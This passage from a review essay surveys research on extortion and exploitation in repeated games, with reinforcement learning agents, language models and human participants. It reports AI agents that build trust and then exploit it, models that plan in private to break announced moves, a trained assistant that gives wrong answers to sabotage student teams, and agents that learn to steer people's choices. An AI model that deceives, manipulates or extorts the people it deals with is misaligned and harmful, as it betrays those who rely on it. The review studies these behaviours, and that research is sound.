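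The same research also helps explain LOLA's early success in producing cooperation. Two LOLA agents cooperate when they look only a few of the opponent's learning steps ahead, but both earn little when they look 20 steps ahead. To test whether the 20-step agents had simply learned to defect, Meulemans and colleagues froze one of them and trained a new naive learner against it. The frozen agent extorted the learner. The two LOLA agents had earned little because each was trying to extort the other.

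### Training that did not produce extortion

Many agents trained for the repeated prisoner's dilemma do not learn to extort. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Harper, Knight and colleagues searched for strategies that scored the highest total against a collection of more than 170 opponents. In most of their searches, they kept the best strategies of each generation and produced variations on them. The PSO Gambler, one of the unbending strategies described earlier, came from this project.

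The researchers then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds in each match. The trained strategies took the top eleven places. They were generally cooperative and did not defect first, but they quickly retaliated against opponents that did. As in Stewart and Plotkin's tournament, winning matches did not bring high scores. One extortionate entry typically won about 151 of its 175 matches but was not among the top scorers.

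The search probably failed to find extortion because of the agent's opponents. They kept no memory between matches, so nothing the agent did in one match could train them for the next. Several also retaliated harshly, and one defected for the rest of the match after the agent's second defection. An extortioner's occasional defections would greatly lower its own score against such an opponent.

The reward may also have mattered. Harper and colleagues suggest that rewarding the difference between the two players' scores might produce something closer to extortion, but they did not try it. In Becks and Milinski's experiment, people began to extort each other when they could win a bonus for finishing ahead.

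*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people with *Q-learning*, a basic form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates of how much each move will eventually earn in each situation. After every round, it adjusts one entry using the payoff it just received and its highest estimate for the next situation. It normally chooses the move with the highest estimate, but at first it often tries moves at random.

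The researchers tested 12 versions of the game, which differed in the reward for mutual cooperation and the chance of another round. They trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners in each. With the standard settings, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all 12 versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. In one version, people cooperated in about 60% of rounds and the algorithms in 0.35%. When the researchers had the algorithms explore much more, however, the algorithms cooperated slightly more than people in the two versions where cooperation was most attractive.

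When they could remember only one round, the Q-learners mostly learned to always defect, play tit-for-tat, play win-stay lose-shift, or cooperate only after both players had defected. These results depended on how the researchers matched the algorithms. When the algorithms changed partners within larger groups, grim trigger became the most common cooperative strategy.

The absence of extortion from this list is weak evidence that training won't produce it. A trained Q-learner always makes the same move in a given situation, while an extortionate memory-one strategy must, in some situations, cooperate with a probability between 0 and 1. These algorithms therefore could not have learned one exactly, even if it would have earned more. They were also naive learners, meaning they could take into account how the other player's current strategy would respond in later rounds, but not how that strategy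 would change.

### Steering a learner in a market

A simulation in *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* shows how slowly a learner can respond and how little the player steering it may gain. Two firms sell the same product, and its price falls as they produce more. One firm used a fixed zero-determinant strategy with χ = 1, which kept their average profits equal. It usually produced a moderate amount but occasionally flooded the market. The other firm, a learner, chose between the low output of a cartel member and the higher output of an ordinary competitor.

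Over about 20 million rounds, the learner settled on the low output. But steering it earned less than ordinary competition would have. Each firm averaged a profit of about 0.054 a round, compared with 0.111 from the formula for ordinary competition. The controlling firm usually produced more than it would in ordinary competition, and flooding the market was expensive.

The strategy stopped working with two learners. The learners adapted mainly to each other and chose the higher output in most rounds. The researchers also proved that a firm cannot extort in this market by switching between two levels of output, but they did not rule out more complicated strategies.

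The designers of this strategy chose the relation between the profits. McAvoy and colleagues did the same when they trained agents to enforce equal payoffs. In one of their experiments, the opponent was a selfish learner and neither player earned anything in most rounds. Both players' payoffs rose on average, but in some runs the selfish learner failed to find the cooperative strategy that would have earned it more. An extortioner could have the same problem if its victim learns badly.

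### How people differ from the algorithms

None of the victims in these experiments was a person, and many had far more time to adapt than a person would. Each naive learner that faced the neural networks of Meulemans and colleagues played 3,200 rounds, and the learner in the market simulation played millions. People in the laboratory experiments usually played between 49 and about 500. The frozen agent of Weis and colleagues is a closer comparison because it adapted within 100 rounds, but it had learned how to adapt by playing a very large number of practice games.

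The extortioners needed even more experience. The training settings of Meulemans and colleagues imply about 1.2 billion rounds of play for an agent trained only against naive learners. Those of Weis and colleagues imply about 60 million for their method, in addition to earlier practice. A company could not play that many rounds with its suppliers, so it would have to train its agent against simulated ones or start with a model that had already learned much of what it needed elsewhere.

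The algorithms were also trained only to increase their own rewards, regardless of whether they were treated fairly. By contrast, students in the German experiment mostly withheld cooperation from the extortionate programs, at their own expense. An agent trained against selfish simulations would therefore demand too much from many people, and both sides would lose money.

If a person refused to be exploited, the outcome would depend on how the agent responded. The agents trained in mixed groups could tell opponents apart by their play. An agent might therefore cooperate with a person who returned cooperation but refused to be exploited. It might defect against someone who simply stopped cooperating, since Weis and colleagues' agents mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not resemble tit-for-tat. Neither study tested this with people.

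Resentment of unfair terms might also fail to protect people from an agent that encountered it during training. If the simulated suppliers refused very unequal terms, as people often do, an agent rewarded for its long-run income would have an incentive to learn how much unfairness they would accept and to set terms just within that limit.

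## How language models play repeated games

The reinforcement learning agents described so far began with no knowledge of the game and usually needed millions of rounds to learn it. A company building a purchasing agent would more likely start with a language model, which has already learned from a huge amount of human writing about bargaining, fairness and the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers have mostly studied these models as released. The models usually cooperate with a cooperative partner, and many switch to plain defection when prompted to compete. Further training can change this. In one experiment, a small language model trained to influence a learning opponent treated that opponent more harshly than an extortioner would.

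### Asking for the whole strategy

Pal and colleagues tested the model on every situation directly, whereas a few games show only how a model responds to the situations that happen to come up. In their prompt, they described a game with two options, L and R, and the conventional payoffs, without using words like "cooperate". They then stated what both players had done in the previous round and asked for a single letter. They asked 50 times about each of the four possible outcomes and 50 times about the opening round. The share of cooperative answers after each outcome gives a memory-one strategy. In the table, the model's own move comes first, as before.

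| Model and year of release | First round | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 0.82 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

In an endless game, all five strategies are partners. If the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies are still Nash equilibria. Claude and GPT-5 always cooperate again after mutual defection, as win-stay lose-shift does, so a player who always defects against them earns slightly more than one who cooperates.

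None of the five strategies is extortionate. An extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, which rules out every model except GPT-4o. An extortioner must also sometimes cooperate after exploiting the other player, and GPT-4o never did.

Llama's strategy is close to a generous zero-determinant strategy. A generous strategy with a factor of nine cooperates with probabilities of 1, 0.28, 1 and 0.55, and Llama's probabilities are 1, 0.26, 0.98 and 0.56. The match may be a coincidence, and 50 answers per outcome are too few to determine the factor precisely.

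The method has two limits for studying extortion. Pal and colleagues chose settings that make a model give nearly the same answer every time, whereas an extortionate memory-one strategy has to randomize between cooperation and defection. The models also saw only one past round, so the results don't show what a model would do after observing a partner for forty rounds. When the researchers described the last two rounds instead, Claude defected after mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the round before that, so its full strategy is less forgiving than the one in the table.

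### What a competitive prompt changes

All five models always defected when Pal and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling them to exploit the other agent. Milder sentences often had the same effect.

| Sentence added | Always or mostly defected | Still cooperated after mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o, GPT-5 | Llama |
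| "Maximize your own number of points" | Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o | GPT-5, Llama |
| "Think about winning" | Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o | GPT-5, Llama |

The instruction to maximize points is the most relevant to business, since it resembles what a firm might tell a purchasing agent. It added little to the original prompt, which already said that the model's reward was its total number of points.

Constant defection is cruder than extortion and usually earns less against a learner. Suppose a learner cooperates throughout a 100-round game with a χ = 3 extortioner, which earns the extortioner about 373 points. A constant defector gets 5 points a round until the learner stops cooperating and 1 point a round afterwards. To match the extortioner's score, it would need the learner to keep cooperating for about 68 rounds.

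Against people, the difference could be much smaller. Students in the German experiment cooperated 22% of the time after a defection. If they had kept doing so against a constant defector, the defector would have averaged about 1.9 points, the same as the χ = 3 program earned from them. But they might well have stopped cooperating with a program that never cooperated.

When told to maximize points, Gemini cooperated after mutual cooperation in 24% of trials and GPT-4o in 30%. This slightly resembles extortion, because an extortioner also cooperates only some of the time after mutual cooperation. But neither model ever cooperated after exploiting the other player, whereas the χ = 3 rule does so 54% of the time. If a player never cooperates at that point, a partner who keeps cooperating gets nothing for it, and play soon settles into mutual defection.

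Small changes in a prompt's wording may greatly affect how a model plays. In the tournaments described below, the prompt also told models to maximize their total score, yet two models related to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o cooperated on more than 85% of moves in long games. Those models could see the match history and had to explain each move, so the wording may not explain the result. Still, an operator can't safely assume that a model will keep cooperating when told to earn more.

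Cooperative instructions can make an agent easy to exploit. When Pal and colleagues told the models to collect many points without exploiting anyone, Claude and GPT-4o cooperated after every outcome, even after the other player had exploited them.

### Tournaments and later models

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes tournaments in which language models played against ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Strategies gained or lost copies in the next phase depending on how well they scored. The researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each round.

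When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) cooperated in 85% of its moves and GPT-4o mini (2024) in 88%. When the chance was 75%, Gemini cooperated in 2% and GPT-4o mini in 96%. Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini died out. Gemini's response was sensible because, with the conventional payoffs, neither cooperation nor extortion can be sustained if the chance of another round is only 25%.

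In the long games, Gemini played more like grim trigger, although Payne and Alloui-Cros call it Machiavellian. It cooperated 99% of the time after mutual cooperation, 3% after being exploited, 20% after exploiting the other player and 8% after mutual defection. An extortioner with χ = 3 would have defected after mutual cooperation far more often. These figures are averages over many opponents and longer histories, so they don't describe a true memory-one strategy. The researchers also ran each tournament only once.

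The tournaments also gave the models little reason to extort. As in Harper and colleagues' search, the opponents kept no memory between matches, and matches averaged about ten rounds even when the chance of ending was lowest.

Language models seem able to adapt to an opponent, which an extortioner would need to do if it started without a plan. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) ran models against 240 classic strategies and found that the models responded within a few rounds when an opponent changed its strategy mid-game.

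*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison so far. It covers 25 models, released by seven developers between 2024 and early 2026, and 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. In the ten games used to measure cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the share of cooperative moves ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano (2025) to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026).

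Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8.3% of moves for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, both released in 2025. Among OpenAI's smaller models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini (2025) and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Size explains part of that fall, since the larger GPT-5.4 (2026) cooperated in 48.4% of moves.

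If a firm replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 Mini in a procurement agent, defection would rise from about 50% to 94% of moves, based on the rates in Affonso's study. Affonso overstates this change by warning that the new model would defect 33 times as often. Even so, a supplier who had learned to trust the agent would suddenly face a much less cooperative partner.

Like Pal and colleagues, Affonso found that most of the leading models reciprocate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent defected. But the two studies conflict on Llama 3.3, which was among the most forgiving models in Pal and colleagues' experiment. In Affonso's, it cooperated only 14.3% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22.2% after its opponent defected. The studies used different games, and Affonso gave the models the full history, told them the number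 of rounds and used settings that allow more random variation. Any of these might explain the conflicting results. A model's behaviour in one version of the game is evidently a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

Models also differ in how they play the last round. In Pal and colleagues' ten-round games with a known end, only GPT-5 defected in the last round, and the other four models cooperated throughout. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro (2025) cooperated in 87% of opening rounds and in more than half of the rounds up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds.

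Affonso describes the Gemini pattern as building trust in order to exploit it, much as the agents that Meulemans and colleagues trained against naive learners did. But a model can defect in the last round without a long-term plan if it detects that the game is about to end. Each of the nine leading models in Affonso's study played each game only once against each fixed opponent, so their exact percentages are uncertain.

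### Announcing one move and making another

A player can extort another in the prisoner's dilemma without communicating, but a real purchasing agent also makes promises. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether models keep their promises. Each agent in a group of five wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move. The agents played six games for ten rounds each. The models were GPT-5.2 (2025), Llama 4 Maverick (2025) and Claude Opus 4.6.

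How often a model departed from the move it had announced depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 did so 96.7% of the time in the diner's dilemma, where five people split a restaurant bill equally and each is tempted to order the expensive dish. In a game where everyone's reward depends on the least effort anyone makes, GPT-5.2 did so 15.3% of the time and Claude never did. In the games with the most broken announcements, the model had already written the breach into its private plan in more than 90% of cases.

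This is fairly good evidence that models will plan to mislead other agents when the rules reward it. But the prompts told the models to maximize their outcome and asked them, before they announced anything, both what they would do and what they would say. That made it easy to plan to say one thing and do another. Shi and colleagues also note that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

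An agent can break its announcement without hurting anyone. In all-Llama groups playing the diner's dilemma, the agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. Each agent averaged 2.99 points, just short of the 3 it would get if everyone always ordered the cheap dish.

Llama did much worse in mixed groups. When one Llama agent announced first in a group with four GPT-5.2 agents, it averaged 0.82 points and they averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Llama acted as though the others would do what they had announced, and ordered the cheap dish while they ordered the expensive one. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten.

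These agents exploited Llama, but they did not extort it, because cooperating was never its best reply. In the diner's dilemma, ordering the expensive dish is always better for an individual, and Llama could have earned about 2 points a round by ordering it, as everyone else did. Llama lost points because it kept trusting the announcements.

Honest announcements don't guarantee fair treatment either. In groups that combined Claude and GPT-5.2, the agents at first usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, although everyone still earned 2 points, the score for mutual defection. A supplier who judged a purchasing agent only by whether it kept its word could similarly come to trust one that openly drove a very hard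 bargain.

### No measured extortion factor

None of the studies reviewed here fits an extortion factor to a frontier model's play. Some compare a model's play with classic strategies, and others report only how often a model cooperates.

Two studies compared language models' play in repeated games with known strategies, but neither included an extortionate one. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three models play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random, then compared the models' play with eight strategies. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) found that models cooperated more when every penalty in the game was ten times larger. They trained a classifier to recognise four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. The classifier could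 only have labelled extortionate play as one of these four or reported low confidence.

| Study | Models tested, with year of release | How the researchers described play |
|---|---|---|
| Fontana and colleagues | Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 (2023), Llama 3 (2024) | Eight classic strategies |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023), Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku (2024), Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | Cooperation after each of four outcomes |
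| Pal and colleagues | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 (2024), Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 (2025) | Nash equilibria, partners and rivals |
| Huynh and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large (2024) | Four classic strategies |
| Affonso | 25 models (2024 to early 2026) | Cooperation after the opponent's last move |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick (2025), Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Broken announcements and payoffs |

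Huynh and colleagues write that Fontana and colleagues' method found extortionate strategies in language models' play, but Fontana and colleagues' list of strategies does not support this.

A proper fit would be useful because one model in Affonso's data had cooperation rates close to those the χ = 3 rule would produce. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) cooperated 62.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 0.4% of the time after its opponent defected. The χ = 3 rule cooperates 54% or 69% of the time after an opponent's cooperation and never after a defection.

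Affonso favours a more ordinary explanation, that the model plays something like grim trigger, which also defects against a cooperating opponent if that opponent defected earlier in the game. To distinguish this from extortion, researchers would have to separate rounds after mutual cooperation from rounds after the model exploited its opponent. Grim trigger always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after exploiting its opponent, whereas an extortioner sometimes cooperates in both cases. Affonso has published the full dataset, so others could run this comparison.

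The studies reviewed here also don't cover the frontier models of late 2026. The most recent, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), appeared in October but compares people with open models that can run on a local computer. Cooperation has changed so much between versions that results for models from early 2026 are weak evidence about their successors.

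### Training a language model against a learner

Released models got their practice at games, if any, only as a by-product of other training. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a language model specifically to influence how its opponent learned. Their method, ShapeLLM, adapts the opponent-shaping algorithms described earlier to language models. Both players were gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model that Google released in 2024.

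The two models played five series in parallel, each consisting of five 20-round games. One model, the naive learner, had only the previous round in its prompt and updated its weights after every game to raise its own reward. The other, the shaper, updated its weights only at the end of the series. Its prompt also included a running count of each of the four outcomes since the series began, which could reveal changes in the learner.

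The payoffs were T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so the temptation to defect was slightly lower than with the conventional values. The researchers repeated the training five times from different random seeds, and each trained pair then played 100 games. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the payoffs for comparison.

| Players | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
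| Two naive learners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaper and naive learner | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Extortioner with χ = 3 and constant cooperator | 3.40 | 1.80 |
| Two constant cooperators | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Two naive learners ended up in mutual defection. When a naive learner played a shaper, the learner kept cooperating while the shaper defected in at least 96% of rounds. With these payoffs, an extortioner can average at most about 3.67 points, however large its χ, because it must leave its victim at least the mutual-defection payoff of 1. The shaper's victim averaged 0.1 points. An extortion factor isn't meaningful here because the learner did worse than it would have under mutual defection.

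Unlike an extortioner's victim, the learner would have scored far higher by always defecting. Its training had left it cooperating even though this lowered its score. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. By then the learner hardly ever defected, so it probably had little chance to discover that defection would score higher. The shaper no longer needed to punish refusal, whereas the manipulator in Christiano's essay does.

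The shaper exploited even learners that were mostly uncooperative at first. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested it against learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and it averaged at least 3.95 points against each. It cooperated for longer with the less cooperative learners before exploiting them. Extra information alone did not explain the shaper's success. When one of two naive learners got a running count of the outcomes within each game, both still ended up with 1 point a round.

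The shaper also learned quickly. The researchers used a single graphics processor, and their published settings imply at most about 150,000 rounds of play, compared with about 60 million for the in-context extortioners of Weis and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the tasks and opponents differed, but it suggests that starting from a language model could greatly reduce the number of rounds this kind of training needs.

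It is less clear that the method would work on people. The shaper's opponent was a two-billion-parameter model that saw one past round and answered with a single letter. The students in the German experiment resisted programs that treated them far better than the shaper treated this opponent. Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test larger models or let the players talk. Talking could help a shaper persuade its opponent, or help the opponent notice what the shaper was doing.

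The shaper's reward affected what it taught the learner. In another version, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the learner's payoffs unchanged. The shaper then led the learner into mutual cooperation and kept cooperating. The learner averaged 2.86 points, close to its payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation.

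## People playing against AI partners

The evidence on whether people would resist an AI that had learned to extort them is indirect. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a model to exploit a small language model, but people might be less compliant. In the earlier experiments with people, the extortionate programs had not learned their strategies. Experiments with language models have mostly given people cooperative partners, and the agents that learned to exploit people did so in other kinds of game.

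### One conversation with a chatbot

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. Of these, 180 played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 54 against each other, and all knew which kind of partner they had. Each person played seven games. Every round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so games lasted about five rounds on average. The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0. GPT-5.2 had no memory of earlier games.

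| Partner and conversation | People | Rounds in which they cooperated | Commonest strategy (estimated share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 49% | Always defect and grim trigger (40% each) |
| AI, one chat before each game | 72 | 84% | Grim trigger (56%) |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 85% | Always cooperate (40%) |
| Person, chat before every round | 54 | 76% | Tit-for-tat (40%) |

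One conversation before each game raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, and talking before every round added almost nothing more. GPT-5.2 behaved much the same with or without chat. It nearly always opened by cooperating, and tit-for-tat described its play best. When cooperation broke down, the person had usually defected first. Anwar and Georgalos think one conversation was enough because GPT-5.2 stated a simple rule and mostly kept to it, which left little to renegotiate.

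The two versions with AI chat took place in Lancaster and the other two in Birmingham, so the comparisons also involve different groups of students. This is unlikely to explain a rise of 35 percentage points, but it could matter more for the difference between AI and human partners, which was only about 8 points overall and 3 in the last three games.

### Why an extortioner needs unconditional cooperation

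These games are long enough for extortion with χ = 3. The extortioner defects in the first round and then cooperates with probabilities of about 0.88 after CC, 0.17 after CD, 1 after DC and 0 after DD. The next table gives the average scores this rule would produce with the experiment's payoffs.

| Person's strategy | Extortioner's average | Person's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 31.9 | 22.0 |
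| Tit-for-tat | 22.1 | 18.7 |
| Grim trigger | 17.9 | 17.3 |
| Always defect | 17.0 | 17.0 |

Steady mutual cooperation would earn each player 30. Of the four strategies in the table, only unconditional cooperation lets an extortioner earn more than that. The extortioner has to defect fairly often to get ahead, and a partner who retaliates wipes out most of the gains. If people do stop retaliating when they can talk to an AI, extortion could become more profitable for the AI than mutual cooperation.

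Even so, an AI that extorted everyone in this experiment would probably have earned less than one that played tit-for-tat. Against the estimated mix of strategies in the version with chat before every round, the χ = 3 rule would average about 24 points and tit-for-tat about 29. To gain from extortion, the agent would have to work out who cooperates unconditionally and extort only them. Against those people, it could earn even more, 37 points, by always defecting.

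The estimate of 40% is also very uncertain. Its published standard error implies a range from about 17% to 63%. If neither player defects, a person who always cooperates makes the same moves as one who plays tit-for-tat or grim trigger. These strategies can differ only in rounds after a defection, which made up 16% of rounds in this version. Strategies that respond to defection, such as win-stay lose-shift and grim trigger, had a combined share of 54%.

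GPT-5.2 also gave people little reason to retaliate. When players could chat before every round, it defected first in at most about six of 378 games. Some of the people classed as unconditional cooperators might have retaliated against a partner that cheated them.

Anwar and Georgalos report that participants carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. That figure is based on 108 cases and combines threats by people with threats by the AI. GPT-5.2 threatened punishment in 64% of the chats before each round, while people did so in 1.6%, so people made only about 14 of the 558 threats. The figure therefore mostly reflects how often GPT-5.2 punished a defection after threatening to, and is weak evidence of whether people bluff.

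People may trust an AI partner because they expect it to be rational and cooperative. *Human Trust of AI Agents*, by Schneier, quotes a paid experiment whose title reports that people expect this of language models. An extortioner could exploit that expectation by promising to play tit-for-tat and following the χ = 3 rule instead. Its opening defection would break the promise at once, but a trusting partner might excuse that as a single lapse. In later rounds, the extortioner would cooperate 88% of the time after mutual cooperation, and a game of about five rounds would give the partner little chance to see a pattern.

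### Selfish partners and the machine penalty

In many earlier experiments, people cooperated less with machines than with other people, a pattern researchers call the *machine penalty*. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2021 study in which people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person but cooperated with it less, and felt less guilty about exploiting it. The penalty would reduce an AI extortioner's income, but for reasons unrelated to its behavior.

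*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model's character affects this. The researchers recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities. The AI partners all ran on GPT-4, a 2023 model, with prompts that gave them different aims. Selfish agents tried to maximise their own score, cooperative agents tried to maximise the joint score, and fair agents balanced the two while slightly favouring themselves. Each student played ten rounds and exchanged messages with the partner before choosing.

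Only the fair agents received about as much cooperation as human partners did. People cooperated about half a standard deviation less with cooperative agents and nearly a full standard deviation less with selfish agents. The results were similar when the researchers did not tell people whether their partner was a person or a machine.

In conversation, the selfish agents reached agreements to cooperate about as often as people did, and students rated them as intelligent as human partners. But the agents often broke the agreements, and the students who met them came to expect other participants to defect too.

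This suggests that people withhold cooperation from an AI they can recognise as selfish. The students changed partners every round, so they could not have been punishing a particular agent to get better treatment from it later. They seem to have learned how the machines in their session behaved and expected the same from the next one. If suppliers reacted the same way, one firm's selfish purchasing agent could make them wary of other firms' agents too.

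An extortioner may be harder to recognise because it cooperates more often than an agent that only pursues its own score. The fair agents also broke some promises, and people still cooperated with them. Across the three kinds of agent, people cooperated most with those that broke a few promises and least with those that broke many. This is only a correlation, and the agents also differed in other ways, but it suggests that people forgive occasional lapses. A patient extortioner lets its partner see only occasional lapses.

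People got a new partner each round, so the experiment can't show whether they would give in to extortion over time. Cooperating never led to better treatment later, so an agent had no way to make cooperation the best reply. The change of partners probably also explains why the cooperative agents did worse here than GPT-5.2 did in Anwar and Georgalos's games, since people could exploit them without retaliation.

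### Practising on a model of human choice

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, came closest to training an agent to extort people. They considered it impractical to train one directly against people, who respond slowly and would have to play far too many games. Instead, they recorded people's choices in ordinary versions of a task and trained a neural network to predict them. They then trained a reinforcement learning agent against this network and tested the agent on new people.

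One of their tasks was a repeated trust game. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and can pass any amount to a trustee. The experimenter triples this amount, and the trustee decides how much of the tripled sum to return. The trained agent played the trustee and could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The training data came from 232 people who invested with a trustee that chose its repayments at random. They generally invested more after a larger repayment.

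An agent rewarded for its total earnings repaid generously at first and then cut its repayments sharply, returning nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% to encourage them to invest more. Against 209 new participants, it earned significantly more than the random trustee.

This is direct evidence that an agent can learn to exploit real people in a repeated game, but the agent did not extort them in the sense used for the prisoner's dilemma. A trustee could extort an investor by always returning half of what it received. For each unit invested, the investor would get back 1.5 and gain 0.5, while the trustee would keep 1.5, three times the investor's gain. The investor would still do best by investing everything in every round. The trained agent instead built up trust and then exploited it, which the game's fixed end encouraged. The agents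 that Meulemans and colleagues trained against naive learners behaved in much the same way.

The agent's behavior also depended on its reward. When Dezfouli and colleagues rewarded it for equalizing the two players' total earnings, it repaid more and the earnings gap narrowed. Investors responded by investing more as the game went on.

In another task, 157 people chose repeatedly between two squares, either of which might hold a reward. The agent decided in advance where to place the rewards, and its goal was to make people prefer one square. It had to assign the same total number of rewards to each. It tended to place rewards on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it, so most of those rewards went unseen. People chose the square the agent favoured 70% of the time.

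The researchers also trained an agent for this task on a simple Q-learning algorithm instead of human data. Against the network that imitated people, it achieved 58%, compared with 76% for the agent trained on that network. Similarly, the strategies of the agents described earlier that learned extortion from naive learners might work much less well on people unless the agents had also practised on something that behaves like a person.

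People differ in how easily an agent can steer them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied manipulation in a similar choice task and in a test of reaction and restraint, and classed 36% of people as resistant. People's choices before the manipulation began partly predicted who would be susceptible. A purchasing agent with long records on many suppliers might likewise learn which ones to press, though nobody has tested this in a bargaining game.

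### Learning from live partners and old records

An agent can learn directly from people if it has very little to learn. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) had people move a mouse or a finger to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on both the person's action and a hidden action by a machine with a different goal.

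In one experiment with 20 people, the machine responded to each person's action according to a simple formula and learned only how strongly to respond. It tried two slightly different strengths, compared its own results and moved towards the better one. After about ten such adjustments, play had reached the best outcome for the machine, at the people's expense. The people had responded well to the bar they saw, but the machine's formula determined which action was best for them, as it does in extortion. Unlike the extortion formula, which requires the other player's payoffs, the machine did not need information about what the people wanted.

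Another experiment in the series supports the theory that adapting slowly can be an advantage. When the machine adjusted its action very quickly to whatever the person did, the outcome moved in the person's favour. The machine gained an advantage only when it kept the same response rule for a whole trial and changed it between trials.

These results do not yet show extortion in a dilemma. People saw a bar instead of a partner's choices, so they had no unfair treatment to resent. The machine's designer also chooses the method it uses. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025), for example, describes an algorithm for the same kind of game that reaches the best outcome for the person.

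A firm could also train an agent on records of how people have dealt with each other. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) did this with recordings of pairs of people working on shared tasks. Although none of the recordings showed one person successfully influencing the other, the agent combined pieces of what it had seen into ways of steering people towards better performance, including on new tasks. It also learned to change a person's strategy, not only their next move. A purchasing agent trained to maximize profit might learn to influence suppliers in the same way from years of correspondence with them.

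Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, trained an AI assistant to harm the people it was supposed to help. It joined 25 teams of three students in a trivia game of 25 rounds. Each round, the students divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted, and the team scored the points that went to correct answers. The assistant was right 75% of the time for the first ten rounds. It then used a model of how the students' trust changed to decide when to give a wrong answer. It lowered the teams' scores, although the students trusted it less as its mistakes mounted. This was sabotage rather than extortion, because the assistant gained nothing from the students' cooperation except the chance to mislead them.

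Researchers have used similar methods to help people. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), an agent was trained on simulated players and then managed a shared resource for groups of four people. The groups produced a larger surplus with the agent than under a simpler rule, but they clearly preferred another method of sharing. So people may dislike an arrangement even if it raises the group's earnings.

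Training an agent to bargain hard may also reduce the two sides' combined earnings. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports 547 negotiations for money between trained agents and 129 people. The researchers chose some agents as the most competitive, one as the most cooperative and one as the fairest. Only negotiations with the fairest agent produced combined earnings comparable to those of two people bargaining with each other.

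### The experiment nobody has reported

None of the studies reviewed here trained an agent to extort real people in a repeated dilemma. The closest studies each omit part of that experiment.

| Study | What the agent learned from | What it learned to do to people | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
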